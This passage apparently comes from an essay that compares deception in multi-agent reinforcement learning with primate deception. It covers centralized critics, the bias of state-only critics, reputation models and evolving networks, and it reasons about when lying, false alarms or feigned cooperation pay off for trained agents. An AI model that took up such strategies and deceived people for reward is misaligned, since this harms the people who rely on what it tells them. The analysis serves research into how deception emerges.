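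In a few games, the centralized critic did worse. In *Dec-Tiger*, two agents face two doors, one with a tiger behind it. They can listen for the tiger, for a small penalty, or open a door. If both open the safe door they earn 20 points, but if they open different doors they lose 100. Agents trained with a centralized critic stopped listening and learned to open a door they had in effect agreed on in advance. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to noisy updates, which make each agent too unpredictable for the other to coordinate with.

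A lie that usually works but loses a lot of reward when it fails might be at the same disadvantage. If so, a critic that sees every agent's history would suppress deception slightly. But the experiments with these games didn't measure deception, and the agents in each game shared a reward.

### When the critic has only the current state

Researchers often give the critic the current state of the environment instead of the agents' histories, because the state is shorter and easier to learn from. Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024) proved in a follow-up paper, *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, that this substitution can change the average update as well as its variance. The state includes where everything is but may leave out what the agents remember.

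Deception often depends on what the victim saw earlier, which the current positions may not show. Suppose the liar now knows whether the victim glanced at the fruit a moment ago. By the time the liar has to decide, the victim has turned away, and everything is in the same place whether it looked or not. A critic that is given the liar's history, or every agent's history, scores the lie at −1 if the victim looked and +1 if it didn't. The liar learns to lie only when the victim didn't look, and earns an average of 0.7.

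A state-only critic has no information about whether the victim knows the truth. If the liar has been lying equally often in both cases, the critic scores both kinds of lie at 0.4, so training encourages the liar to lie even when the victim knows. The liar ends up lying every time and earns only 0.4.

| How the algorithm scores a lie, compared with silence | Victim looked | Victim didn't look | What the liar learns |
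| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Critic with the liar's history | −1 | +1 | Lie only if the victim didn't look |
| Critic with everyone's histories | −1 | +1 | Lie only if the victim didn't look |
| Critic with the current state only | +0.4 | +0.4 | Lie every time |
| Full return, with the state-only critic as a baseline | −1 | +1 | Lie only if the victim didn't look |

In this example, the state-only critic makes lies more common but less skilful. But if the victim looked 60% of the time, the average reward for a lie would be −0.2, and training would at first discourage all lies, including the 40% that would have worked. So state-only critics may increase or reduce deception, depending on the average reward for lies told without regard to whether the victim is looking.

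Critics that see only the state also give no credit for checking. Suppose the liar has to look up to find out whether the victim is watching, and looking up raises the expected reward it can get from 0.4 to 0.7. The fruit and the victim are in the same place whether or not the liar looked up, and the liar's new knowledge is not part of the state. The critic's estimate therefore doesn't rise, and training doesn't reinforce looking up. This is a serious omission for anyone studying the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis, because keeping track of who has seen what is much of what primates need their intelligence for under that hypothesis.

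Lyu and colleagues calculate how large the error can be in Dec-Tiger, using agents that listen twice and then open whichever door seems safer. If both have heard the tiger on the left twice, listening once more would lead them to open the right-hand door and earn about 20. The state-only critic assigns that extra round of listening a value of about −18, because the state includes the tiger's location but not how much the agents have found out.

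### When the bias disappears

The bias in the lie example arises because the algorithm uses the critic's estimate in place of what actually happened. The bias disappears if the algorithm uses the full return instead and the critic only supplies the expectation to subtract, called a *baseline*. Amato notes that a baseline can be anything that doesn't depend on the agent's action. Subtracting it doesn't change the average update, but can make the updates less noisy.

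Suppose the liar lies half the time, so that a state-only critic predicts 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 before the liar acts. If the victim looks, a lie scores −1 − 0.2 = −1.2 and silence scores 0 − 0.2 = −0.2, so the lie is still 1 worse. If the victim doesn't look, the lie scores 0.8 and silence −0.2, so the lie is 1 better. Any other baseline would cancel out the same way.

Many training methods fall between these extremes. They count the actual rewards for some number of steps and then use the critic's estimate for the rest of the game. If the victim reacts within those steps, the algorithm takes into account whether the lie worked. If the victim reacts later, part of the bias remains.

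A critic that receives both the state and every agent's history avoids the bias. In theory its updates have the most variance, but Lyu and colleagues generally found that it performed well, and they recommend it.

The bias is also small when agents have little to remember. The state-only critic performed best in most of the StarCraft battles, and Lyu and colleagues attribute this to each agent seeing nearby units and rarely needing information about distant ones. They add that many popular test environments are similar. An agent that can see what it needs has little reason to lie and is unlikely to be lied to, so good results in these environments don't show that a state-only critic would be harmless in a game of deception.

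### Physical deception

*Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017), one of the first studies to use centralized critics, included a task called *physical deception*. In its smallest version, two cooperating agents and one adversary moved around a flat arena with two landmarks, one of which was the target. The cooperating agents knew which landmark was the target. They received more reward the closer the nearest of them was to it, but lost reward when the adversary got close. The adversary was also rewarded for getting close to the target but didn't know which landmark it was, so it had to watch the others.

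The researchers compared their new training method, MADDPG, with an existing one, DDPG. In DDPG, each agent's critic received only that agent's own observations and actions. In MADDPG, each agent still had its own critic, but the critic received every agent's observations and actions.

The cooperating agents trained with MADDPG learned to split up and cover both landmarks in about 94% of cases. Against them, adversaries trained with DDPG reached the target only 16.4% of the time. When the cooperating agents were trained with DDPG, one of them typically went straight to the target with the adversary following, while the other wandered off. These agents never deceived an adversary trained with MADDPG, and with four landmarks they failed to deceive even one trained with DDPG.

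This is the clearest case in which agents trained with centralized critics deceived more successfully. But it doesn't show that these critics favour deception in particular, because MADDPG agents were better at nearly everything. In a purely cooperative task where one agent tells another which landmark to go to, the listener reached the correct landmark 84% of the time with MADDPG and 32% with DDPG. Adversaries trained with centralized critics were also harder to fool. If every agent has a centralized critic, both lying and detection improve, and it isn't obvious which improves more.

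The adversary's 16.4% success rate is also hard to interpret. An adversary that went to one of the two landmarks at random would succeed half the time. The agents may have drawn the adversary to the wrong landmark, or the adversary may have been poorly trained and often reached neither.

The agents mostly conceal the target by covering both landmarks. The adversary learns nothing from their positions, as Bob learned nothing from Alice when she walked straight ahead. The agent at the wrong landmark comes closer to deceiving the adversary, since approaching a landmark normally suggests that it is worth reaching. Acting as a decoy doesn't reduce the agents' reward, because the reward depends only on whichever agent is closest to the target. The designers also penalized the agents for letting the adversary get close to the target, so the incentive to mislead came from the reward.

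The proof that both kinds of critic give the same average update assumes accurate critics, which may be why Lowe and colleagues' results seem to conflict with it. DDPG reuses stored experience from earlier games, in which the other agents behaved differently, so a critic that receives only one agent's information learns from outdated outcomes. A critic that also receives the others' actions can still learn from old games, because the same combination of actions in the same situation has the same immediate effect, whatever policies produced it. MADDPG's advantage may therefore come mostly from a more accurate critic during training.

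If so, the advantage should shrink with methods that learn only from recent games. Amato reports that researchers no longer use MADDPG much, though they have widely adopted its centralized critics. Lyu and colleagues cite recent work in which decentralized critics do well with one of the newer methods.

The state-only bias probably had little effect in the physical deception task, because Lowe and colleagues' agents had no memories for the critic to leave out. Their lack of memory also limits what we can learn about primates from the task. An adversary without memory can be fooled about where the target is, but it can't remember that an agent tricked it a moment ago.

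### Training on what others believe

In Rescue the General, the hidden-role game with the optional deception bonus, Aitchison and colleagues considered a critic that received the observations of all the players. They found no significant difference in its estimates of future reward, so they chose the simpler option of basing each soldier's estimate only on its own observations. This agrees with the proof that extra information averages out, but it is a weak test, because they mention it in a single sentence and compared the estimates, not how much the soldiers deceived one another. Blue also won most games, so knowing who was where may not have helped much to predict the result.

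However, the researchers helped red much more through the *deception module*, the additional network behind the deception bonus. Every soldier had one, and it also learned to predict the other soldiers' roles and next actions.

When the module predicted what another soldier believed about its owner, the training target was that soldier's actual prediction. Suppose the module estimated that a blue soldier gave the red soldier a 20% chance of being red, but the blue soldier's network actually gave 60%. Training would move the estimate towards 60%. The module learned to predict actions in the same way, using the probabilities that the other soldiers' networks gave to each action. No soldier had to infer another's predictions or action probabilities from its behaviour, because the algorithm could read them directly.

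No primate can do this. A chimpanzee may work out what a rival has seen by following his gaze, but she finds out whether she was right only if he does something revealing, such as searching her hiding place. If he becomes suspicious but sits still, she learns nothing. Red's module, by contrast, got a correction even when blue did nothing.

The proof about critics doesn't apply here, because the privileged information goes into the reward. Replacing a centralized critic with an accurate decentralized one doesn't change the reward the agents pursue. But without access to the other soldiers' beliefs, the algorithm would have had to estimate the bonus some other way, probably less accurately, and might have rewarded red for actions that didn't mislead anyone.

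Red's policy never received the module's predictions as input, so during play red couldn't check what a blue soldier believed. But it had learned which actions tend to mislead soldiers like that one.

This help very likely increases deception. Red deceived others only when it received the bonus, and the bonus depended on the module. But the experiment can't separate the effect of accurate information about beliefs from the effect of being rewarded for changing them. Researchers could do so by keeping the bonus but training the module only on what red could observe, such as whether a blue soldier shot at it or let it pass. If red still learned to deceive, access to others' minds would matter less than the reward.

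As a step in this direction, Aitchison and colleagues suggest inferring the other soldiers' policies from their observed actions. Lowe and colleagues tried something similar in a cooperative communication task, where agents learned approximate models of one another's policies. Although the models were fairly inaccurate, the agents succeeded just as often and learned about as fast as they did with the true policies. But the models learned from the other agents' private observations as well as their actions, so they still had more information than a monkey does. Both agents were also rewarded for the same outcome, so neither would have gained from being hard to predict.

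## Can deception pay when nobody remembers the last game?

A monkey that cheats a companion will probably see that companion the next day and for years afterwards. Artificial agents may remember what happened earlier in a game, but for most of them the training program wipes that memory when the game ends, and the next game may bring different partners.

Forgetting seems to favour liars, because each starts the next game with a clean record. But it also removes one of the main reasons to deceive, since a cheat doesn't need to hide cheating that nobody will remember. In McNally and Jackson's model, deception does better than open cheating only when others treat known cheats worse than helpers. Wiping memories between games therefore probably reduces deception that protects a reputation and increases one-off lies. None of the experiments that give agents memories or reputations has measured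 either effect.

### How monkeys respond to false alarms

Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for different predators. A leopard alarm sends listeners into trees, and an eagle alarm makes them look up or run into bushes. In experiments published in 1988 and summarized in *Function and Intention in the Calls of Non-Human Primates* (1996), Cheney and Seyfarth repeatedly played a recording of one monkey's leopard alarm to a listener when no leopard was near, and the listener soon stopped responding. When she then heard the same monkey's eagle alarm, she responded as strongly as she would to seeing an eagle.

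The experiments also used two calls that vervets give on meeting a neighbouring group, a long trill called a *wrr* and a harsher *chutter*. Listeners that had learned to ignore one monkey's wrr also ignored that monkey's chutter, so their distrust depended on what a call was about rather than how it sounded. A vervet that gave too many false leopard alarms would lose the use of that alarm, but other vervets would still respond to its eagle alarms.

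Tufted capuchins, South American monkeys, sometimes give false alarms around food. Wheeler (2009), in *Monkeys crying wolf?*, studied this in a wild group of 23 to 28 in Argentina by hanging wooden platforms with banana pieces from trees. The capuchins' alarm call for wild cats and snakes sounds like a hiccup. Wheeler counted a call as deceptive only if nothing resembling a predator was present and no other monkey was attacking the caller or had called in the previous minute. The caller also had to hiccup at least twice within three seconds, as capuchins do when a threat is serious.

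Wheeler recorded 25 false alarms by 13 monkeys in 321 experiments, and subordinates gave 24 of them. Among the monkeys he watched at least 20 times, seven of the eight subordinates gave a false alarm in their first 20 experiments, and none of the four dominants did (p = 0.010). A dominant monkey doesn't need to deceive the others, because it can push them off the platform. Most callers also gave more false alarms when the bananas lay on three platforms or fewer, where a few animals could monopolize them. Wheeler had predicted more false alarms when there was less food, but found no such effect.

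According to *Can monkeys mislead?* (Akst, 2009), a news report on the study, 40% of the false alarms made at least one nearby monkey flee. Wheeler told Akst that the callers may not have meant to mislead anyone. Competing for food is stressful, and the stress may produce the call. A monkey could then learn that calling leads to bananas.

Wheeler (2010), in *Decrease in alarm call response among tufted capuchins in competitive feeding contexts*, then followed one listener at a time and noted what it did when another monkey gave an alarm for no visible reason. Away from contested food, the listener fled after 12 of 44 alarms (27.3%). At the platforms, it fled after 8 of 105 (7.6%). It was about as likely in both places to look around without fleeing, which is a much smaller sacrifice than abandoning food. The 7.6% is compatible with Akst's 40%, because a caller needs only one of several neighbours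 to run.

Wheeler's second prediction, that monkeys on or next to a platform would ignore alarms most because they had the most food to lose, was less well supported. Those next to a platform fled more often (4 of 17) than those on one (2 of 30) or further away (2 of 54). So the capuchins may not be guarding against deception in particular. The University of Kent paper *Proximate mechanisms underlying tactical deception and counter-deception in capuchin monkeys* raises the possibility that listeners still take the call to mean that a cat is near, but risk ignoring it to keep their food.

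Some primates may not be sceptical of alarm calls. Wang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Do golden snub-nosed monkeys use deceptive alarm calls during competition for food?*, also found false alarms around food. But the monkeys responded to alarms more often when competition was high, and the researchers found no direct evidence of counter-deception.

The vervets learned to trust one caller's alarms less, whereas the capuchins trusted alarms less in certain situations, whoever gave them. Learning about a situation doesn't require remembering any individual, so artificial agents might do it even if they forget every game.

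### Cooperators, defectors and deceivers

McNally and Jackson worked out when cheaters benefit from hiding their cheating. In their model, members of a very large population meet in pairs and play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which a helper loses *c* and the partner gains *b*. Each individual has one of three strategies. *Conditional cooperators* try to help only those who help others. *Honest defectors* never help and don't conceal it. *Tactical deceivers* never help either, but lose *d* by hiding this, for example by cheating only when nobody is watching.

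Conditional cooperators make mistakes, or haven't yet met a partner often enough to judge it, so they help honest defectors in a share *s* of rounds. Deception hides a cheat with probability *q*. When it fails, the cooperator still helps with probability *s*, so a deceiver receives help in a share q + (1 − q)s of rounds, which equals q + s − qs. If *x* is the share of conditional cooperators in the population, *y* the share of tactical deceivers and *z* the share of honest defectors, the average payoffs per round are:

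- conditional cooperator: (b − c)x − c(q + s − qs)y − csz
- tactical deceiver: b(q + s − qs)x − d
- honest defector: bsx

Subtracting the honest defector's payoff from the deceiver's leaves bq(1 − s)x − d. Deceivers therefore do better than honest defectors only if

bq(1 − s)x > d

The term *b*(1 − *s*) is the help that a known cheat misses out on, *q* is how often deception recovers it, and *x* is how often there is a cooperator to deceive.

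The payoffs below are for a population in which almost everyone is a conditional cooperator. They use b = 1.5, c = 0.5 and s = 0.2, the values in McNally and Jackson's main examples, along with d = 0.2.

| | Deception usually works (q = 0.8) | Deception works half the time (q = 0.5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rounds in which a deceiver receives help | 84% | 60% |
| Deceiver's payoff | 1.06 | 0.70 |
| Conditional cooperator's payoff | 1.00 | 1.00 |
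| Honest defector's payoff | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Share of cooperators above which deceivers beat honest defectors | 21% | 33% |

With q = 0.8, bq(1 − s) is 1.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.96, so deceivers do better than honest defectors when *x* is above 0.2 / 0.96 ≈ 0.21. With q = 0.5, the product is 0.6 and *x* must be above a third. In both cases, deceivers in a population of cooperators do much better than open cheaters would, but only deceivers with q = 0.8 also do better than the cooperators and can spread among them.

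The deceivers' success doesn't last, because they replace the cooperators they deceive. Once cooperators fall below 21% of the population, honest defectors do better than deceivers, because they receive nearly as much help and lose no payoff to a disguise. When only deceivers remain, each earns −0.2, while an honest defector would earn 0. The population ends up with no cooperation and no deception.

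Deception can persist if it works less well as it becomes more common. McNally and Jackson suggest that cooperators would get better at spotting deceivers with practice, and model this by setting *q* to 1 − *y*, so a deceiver's chance of success falls from nearly 1 when deceivers are rare to nearly 0 when they are common. With the values above, the population settles at about 68% conditional cooperators and 32% deceivers. Both types earn about 0.56 per round, a little over half of what cooperators earn without deceivers, and an honest defector would earn only 0.2. If deceiving takes less from a deceiver's payoff, the share of deceivers rises, but if it rises too far, honest defectors can invade and cooperation collapses again.

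Now suppose that conditional cooperators help known cheats as readily as anyone else. Then *s* is 1, the left side of the condition is zero, and deception never beats open cheating. Deceivers receive the same help as honest defectors and lose *d* without gaining anything. McNally and Jackson assume that *s* is below 1, but their payoff formulas still make sense at that value. The formulas also imply that cooperation would disappear. A cooperator earns *bx* − *c* and an honest defector earns *bx*, so defectors spread until no cooperators are left to cheat.

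### Do more cooperative primates deceive more?

If concealed cheating is an important use of deception, species that cooperate in more ways should deceive more. McNally and Jackson tested this prediction by comparing 24 primate species: three prosimians (the group that includes lemurs), seven monkeys from the Americas, ten from Africa and Asia, and four apes. They scored each species' cooperativeness from 0 to 3, with one point each for forming coalitions, sharing food and caring for the young of others. They allowed for shared ancestry, the number of scientific papers on each species, and the *neocortex ratio*, which is the size of the neocortex divided by the size of the rest of the brain.

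More cooperative species had significantly higher rates of deception, both among free-ranging animals (p = 0.010) and with captive animals included (p = 0.005). If McNally and Jackson used natural logarithms, each additional kind of cooperation multiplied the deception measure by about 2.6 among free-ranging animals and about 2 in the full data. Neocortex ratio did not predict deception. Because Byrne and Corp's correlation was with neocortex volume, McNally and Jackson also tested volume. Cooperativeness still predicted deception (p = 0.013 and 0.007), and neocortex volume did not (p = 0.64 and 0.51).

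McNally and Jackson call this initial support for their hypothesis rather than an authoritative test. The deception records are anecdotal, and the cooperation scores are also weak because they record only whether anyone has reported a behaviour, so a species that shares food once a year scores the same as one that shares every day. Researchers also find it hard to publish evidence that a species doesn't do something. Taking into account the number of papers on each species reduces this problem but probably doesn't remove it.

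The result also doesn't show that the deceivers were hiding their cheating from cooperators. Deception can also help animals in mating and in fights, and an animal may care for another's infant regardless of how its mother has behaved. Animals in species with many kinds of cooperation may attend more closely to one another, which could help them deceive in any situation. McNally and Jackson predict more specifically that forms of cooperation in which helpers give up more should attract more deception. Testing this would require records of what the deceiver gained each time.

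### What wiping memories does to a liar

An agent that plays one round with a stranger and then forgets everything doesn't know who has cheated before, so it can't treat cheats differently. In that case deception never beats open cheating, so wiping memories removes the reason to hide past cheating. It also tends to remove cooperation, which leaves less to gain from cheating.

Agents regain some reason to hide what they have done when they meet many times in one episode. The soldiers in Rescue the General wear distinctive colours, so a red soldier that shoots at somebody has reason to conceal it until the game ends. How often agents meet within a game therefore matters more than the fact that the game ends. In the model's terms, *s* falls as partners have more chances to judge one another.

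A one-off lie works the other way, because the liar gains at once and loses later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lie wins 3 units of fruit. The victim finds out half the time, and from then on refuses favours worth 0.5 units at each meeting. The expected loss is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 units per remaining meeting, so the liar comes out ahead if fewer than 12 meetings remain. A monkey with years of meetings ahead would therefore lose by lying, while an agent near the end of an episode would gain. In the last meeting, any lie that brings an immediate gain is worth telling. If this reasoning is right, agents should lie more towards the end of a game, and researchers could check this in any environment where they can identify lies.

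Capuchins lie even though they have hundreds of meetings ahead, perhaps because a false alarm is hard to expose. A monkey that flees one can't tell whether the caller lied or mistook a moving branch for a cat. If the chance of discovery were 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 2, the lie in the example would leave the liar better off with up to 600 meetings left. The prospect of future meetings deters only lies that the victim is likely to discover.

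Starting afresh each episode also changes how dangerous it is to ignore a warning. If a monkey loses 1 unit of food by fleeing and the equivalent of 100 by ignoring a real predator, it should flee whenever more than one alarm in a hundred is real. False alarms can therefore become very common before listeners do better by ignoring alarms. An agent caught by a simulated leopard loses only the reward it could still have earned in that episode. If that is 10 units, and fleeing still loses 1, the agent should ignore alarms once fewer than one in ten is real. This makes agents harder to frighten away from food, unless the designer sets a very large penalty for dying.

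The effect of wiping memories depends on the kind of deception. It suppresses pretending to be a helper, the kind that McNally and Jackson model. It should increase lies that victims would otherwise discover and punish. It makes little difference to the young monkey's scream, as long as his mother rarely finds out that nobody was hurting him. Most multi-agent training has short episodes and little stable cooperation among agents with separate rewards, so the loss of reasons to deceive probably outweighs the loss of punishment, but this is a judgement rather than a measurement.

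### What the network still remembers

Training changes an agent's network weights in response to what happens in each game, so earlier games still affect how it behaves. The agent loses the record of those games unless it stores memories, as some language-model agents do. If alarms given near food turn out to be false in most games, the network learns to ignore alarms near food. It reaches the same result as the capuchins, and perhaps more reliably, because an agent can learn from being caught by a leopard and a monkey can't.

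The weights usually can't store the fact that a particular agent lied. If partners change from game to game and nothing identifies them, a listener can learn only how much to trust a kind of signal in a kind of situation. A liar therefore makes listeners trust everyone who uses the signal less. If one agent in ten always lies and the others are honest, listeners learn to treat every alarm as 90% reliable, including the liar's.

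Training also doesn't penalize the liar for this damage, because it scores a lie only by the reward the liar receives later in the same episode. Listeners become more suspicious only after their weights have changed, and the influence the liar loses in later games never counts against the lie that helped cause the loss. A monkey loses influence within her own lifetime, which lowers her fitness even if she never connects the loss with her lies. Agents that forget each game should therefore lie more readily at first, and their signals should lose credibility sooner. After that they may deceive one another less than monkeys do, because listeners no longer respond to the signals.

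The weights can store lessons about individuals if agents can tell who they are facing. Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained groups of six agents, each with its own network, to play *Chicken*. In this game, two agents each play either hawk or dove. A hawk that meets a dove earns 5 and the dove loses 2. Two doves earn nothing, and two hawks lose 10 each. Each episode was a single round against a random partner, and an agent observed only its partner's identifying number.

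If a partner plays hawk with probability *p*, playing dove earns −2p on average and playing hawk earns 5 − 15p. Hawk is better only when *p* is below 5/13, or about 38%. An agent should play dove against partners that usually play hawk, and hawk against those that usually play dove. Because each agent knew whom it was facing, each pair could settle separately which of them would yield.

Rachum and colleagues trained 300 groups, and stable hierarchies formed in which higher agents played hawk against lower ones and the lower ones gave way. The groups arrived at 248 different hierarchies, only 17 of which contained a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. No agent was a natural leader, so rank depended on chance events in early play. The agents had no memory of earlier episodes, but their weights recorded who dominated whom. Two trained agents could even pass on the hierarchy to four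 untrained ones, which typically reproduced 80% of the rankings among the agents they replaced.

The hierarchies depended on agents recognizing their partners. As the researchers more often replaced the partner's number with a random one, the differences between dominant and subordinate agents shrank.

The experiment didn't measure deception, and its agents had no signals they could use to mislead one another. Rank matters for deception, though, since nearly all the false alarms in Wheeler's study came from subordinate capuchins, which could not win the food openly. Agents that can't recognize one another are unlikely to develop this kind of rank unless some are stronger than others, so they may lack the subordinate's motive to lie. A simple extension would let an agent give an alarm that frightens its partner off. If the agents behave like the capuchins, those at the bottom of the hierarchy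 should learn to give false alarms, unlike those at the top. Researchers could also let agents give up some reward to display another agent's number, so that they could impersonate a dominant agent.

### Experiments with reciprocity and reputation

Deceivers can exploit conditional cooperation, but giving agents a memory is not enough to produce it. *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, whose robots helped clones and avoided helping strangers, also describes robots with a memory. Each robot kept the same partner throughout a trial, and one input to its network recorded the share of times its partner had freed it when it got stuck. In ten runs of 2,000 generations among unrelated robots, helping stayed rare, and robots didn't help more when their partners had been helpful.

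The networks could return favours. When the researchers selected directly for this behaviour, they bred a robot that helped only helpful partners, and this type could spread among selfish robots once it was common enough. But turning a selfish robot into an efficient reciprocator took at least 15 mutations, and the early ones were harmful. Some robots with a partial version of the behaviour were so attracted to their partners that they neglected to eat. Without reciprocators there is no reputation worth faking, so this experiment could not have produced McNally and Jackson's kind of deceiver. The researchers also didn't look for deception.

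In *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2019), Eccles, Hughes and colleagues built reciprocity into the reward instead. They trained one selfish agent, the *innovator*, alongside four *imitators* in Cleanup, a game in which apples grow only if somebody cleans the water supply. An imitator earned the ordinary reward but lost some of it whenever it was more or less helpful than the innovator. In one version, helpfulness was the amount of waste an agent had recently cleaned up. In another, a network learned to estimate how the innovator's actions affected the imitator's future reward.

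The selfish innovator learned to clean because the imitators stopped cleaning whenever it did, and then the apples ran out for everyone. Groups with imitators earned far more than groups of selfish agents. Cleaning and total reward quickly fell when Eccles and colleagues put copies of the trained innovator together without imitators and let them keep learning.

Eccles and colleagues also tried imitators that copied only the innovator's general way of playing, without matching its helpfulness. These groups did no better than selfish ones. They explain that such imitators don't respond within an episode to what the innovator has just done, so the innovator gets no feedback to learn from. This fits the argument about liars, because an offender can't learn from a penalty that arrives only in later games.

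Eccles and colleagues measured cooperation, not deception, and pretending to clean would have been a poor strategy in their set-up. The imitators' extra reward depended on what the innovator had actually done, whereas a monkey that returns favours has to rely on what it saw. Training would therefore have corrected any imitator that was fooled.

In *Fairness and Cooperation between Independent Reinforcement Learners through Indirect Reciprocity* (Smit and Santos, 2024), agents had public reputations. In each of 250,000 interactions, one of 50 agents could give up 1 point to give another agent 10. Observers then labelled the donor good or bad by a fixed rule, and later donors could consider the label. Each agent learned separately, keeping a running estimate of the reward from helping and from refusing each kind of partner.

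The results depended heavily on the rule observers used to judge agents. Under *stern judging*, it is good to help a good agent or refuse to help a bad one, and bad to do the opposite, so agents can punish a cheat without harming their own reputation. Agents learned to cooperate at a high rate under this rule, and the 5 agents in the minority group did about as well as the 45 in the majority. When observers used stern judging only within each group, and judged all help between groups as good and all refusals as bad, some populations settled into cooperation that benefited only the majority.

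Reputations give agents something to lie about, but Smit and Santos didn't allow lying or measure deception. Observers recorded the wrong label 1% of the time at random, and agents couldn't make errors in their own favour more likely. The experiment would directly test McNally and Jackson's model if agents could, for example, give up a little of their payoff to make observers more likely to record a refusal as help.

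The model also gives a rough idea of how good the deception would have to be. In a population of cooperators, a deceiver does better than the others only if it receives help in more than 1 − (c − d)/b of rounds. With b = 10, c = 1 and d = 0.2, this is 92%, compared with 80% with the worked example's values. When helping takes little from the helper and greatly benefits the recipient, a deceiver gains very little by not helping and loses a lot each time others see through it. Researchers looking for deception should therefore use games in which helping takes more from the helper.

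Stern judging may also invite slander. It counts refusing to help a bad agent as good, so an agent that could ruin its partner's reputation could then refuse to help it and still look good. Slander would not protect the agent in this way under a rule that counts every refusal as bad. This follows from the rules, but finding out whether agents learn to do it would take an experiment.

To isolate the effect of forgetting, researchers could give such agents a way to falsify their records and then erase all reputations after every 10, 100 or 1,000 interactions. The model predicts that agents would mostly refuse openly when records last briefly, and would try harder to hide their refusals when records last longer. If they hid refusals just as often when records lasted briefly, something other than reputation must be making deception worthwhile.

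## Can networks of fixed size, which never reproduce, test a theory about growing brains?

Remembering who has cheated takes brain tissue, and an animal has to feed that tissue all its life. *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence* (McNally, Brown and Jackson, 2012) reports that the human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses 20% of its oxygen and 25% of its glucose. The Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis has to explain why primates evolved an organ that uses so much energy. In most multi-agent training, the network stays the same size throughout, and an agent loses no reward by using all of it.

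Training fixed-size networks against each other can test whether rivalry makes agents deceptive, but not whether it makes brains grow. It probably also produces too much elaborate deception, because agents get the capacity for it without a penalty. In two models where brains could grow but larger ones carried a penalty, social competition did lead to larger brains, though only one of these models includes anything like lying.

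### What free capacity does to deception

Lein, Aprili and colleagues (2025), in *The meaning of social complexity*, break the hypothesis into steps. A more complex society makes some mental task harder, so animals make more mistakes and leave fewer offspring. Selection then favours devoting more resources to the brain, provided the benefit outweighs the extra energy used. In their example, animals fight or give way over food, as in the game of Chicken, and remember past opponents. A longer memory prevents some mistakes but uses more energy. If mistakes do little harm, selection won't favour a longer memory, however complex the society.

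A network of fixed size can go through the first two steps but not the third. Rivals make its task harder and its reward falls, but it can only adjust the weights it already has. If it has too few to improve further, the arms race stalls because of the network's size rather than anything about its rivals.

An agent loses no reward by using more of its network, up to the network's fixed size, whereas an animal needs food to maintain extra brain tissue. If a trick won an animal 1% more food but needed brain tissue that used up 2% more, selection would remove it. An agent would learn the same trick. Training should therefore produce more deception that takes a lot of computing, such as keeping track of what each companion has seen, than evolution would.

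This difference probably matters less for simple tricks. The robots that evolved misleading blue lights had only 30 connections in their networks, and an animal could easily support the equivalent. Having capacity without needing to grow or feed it also helps victims, who can learn to detect lies that an animal would have to put up with. Whether liars or victims benefit more is an open question.

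### Networks that pay for each neuron

McNally, Brown and Jackson let networks grow. Each of 50 individuals had a small network that took both players' payoffs from the previous round and produced a probability of cooperating. Between input and output, it could have up to ten nodes for computing and ten for memory. A network with neither kind always repeated its first move. Mutations added and removed nodes, and the researchers measured intelligence by the number of nodes.

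Each network played every other network repeatedly in one of two games. In the *snowdrift game*, two drivers are stuck and either can dig. Each would rather the other did it, but digging alone is better than staying stuck.

| What happens in a round | Prisoner's dilemma | Snowdrift game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both cooperate | 6 | 5 |
| The player refuses and the other cooperates | 7 | 8 |
| The player cooperates and the other refuses | 1 | 2 |
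| Both refuse | 2 | 1 |

An individual's fitness was its average payoff per round minus 0.01 for every node, and fitter individuals left more offspring. The penalty was mild, because a network with all 20 nodes lost 0.2 per round, which it could recover in the prisoner's dilemma by turning mutual refusal into mutual cooperation in one round out of 20. The researchers ran each game ten times, for 50,000 generations each time.

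Some of the networks that evolved resembled *tit for tat*, which copies the opponent's last move, or *Pavlov*, which repeats its own move after a good payoff. Many took several past rounds into account. The researchers measured selection for intelligence in each generation by the covariance between fitness and number of nodes, which is positive when larger networks do better. This selection was strongest when cooperation had begun to rise above the level expected in a single round, which is zero in the prisoner's dilemma and 23% in the snowdrift game. Extra nodes help less when everyone refuses to cooperate, because there is nothing to work out, or when nearly everyone cooperates, because a simple cooperator does well enough.

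McNally and colleagues also report a Machiavellian arms race, in which intelligent strategies select for more intelligent ones. In the snowdrift game, selection for intelligence was stronger when tit for tat and Pavlov were more common (rank correlations of 0.20 and 0.24). In the prisoner's dilemma, this held only when at least half of all moves were cooperative (0.55 and 0.32). Below that level, the correlations were slightly negative, and stronger selection was instead associated with less cooperative strategies that still responded to the opponent.

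Some of the networks were *false cooperators*, which cooperated at first, then switched to refusing, and sometimes cooperated once more after many refusals. This fits Byrne and Whiten's definition of deception fairly well, because an opening act of cooperation normally comes from a cooperator. In Scientific American's *Cooperative Neural Networks Suggest How Intelligence Evolved*, McNally describes a race in which some networks learned to cheat and others learned to detect the cheats. But the published analysis sorts strategies into four types (always cooperate, always refuse, tit for tat and Pavlov) and does not count false cooperators. It shows that responsive strategies selected for larger networks, but not how much of that selection was due to deception.

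Greater intelligence did not make the population more cooperative on average. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation was less common when networks were larger (a rank correlation of −0.23). In the snowdrift game the correlation was close to zero (+0.0089), and it was statistically significant only because there were so many generations to compare. In both games, larger networks made extreme levels of cooperation more likely.

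The experiment most relevant to agent training, the same games with no penalty for nodes, is missing. If false cooperators became more common without the penalty, the increase would be a direct estimate of how much ordinary training inflates this kind of deception.

### Brains that win mates

*The dynamics of Machiavellian intelligence* (Gavrilets and Vose, 2006) models a population of 50 to 150 animals in which males compete for mates. A male's genes set his learning ability and his cerebral capacity, the number of social strategies his brain can hold. Males occasionally invent strategies and learn others from one another. Each strategy adds a fixed amount to a male's strength in contests, and males who win more contests father more offspring.

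Brains make survival less likely. With learning ability *a* and capacity *c*, each measured as a fraction of its maximum, the chance of surviving to adulthood is

v = exp(−0.5 × [(a/2)² + (c/2)²])

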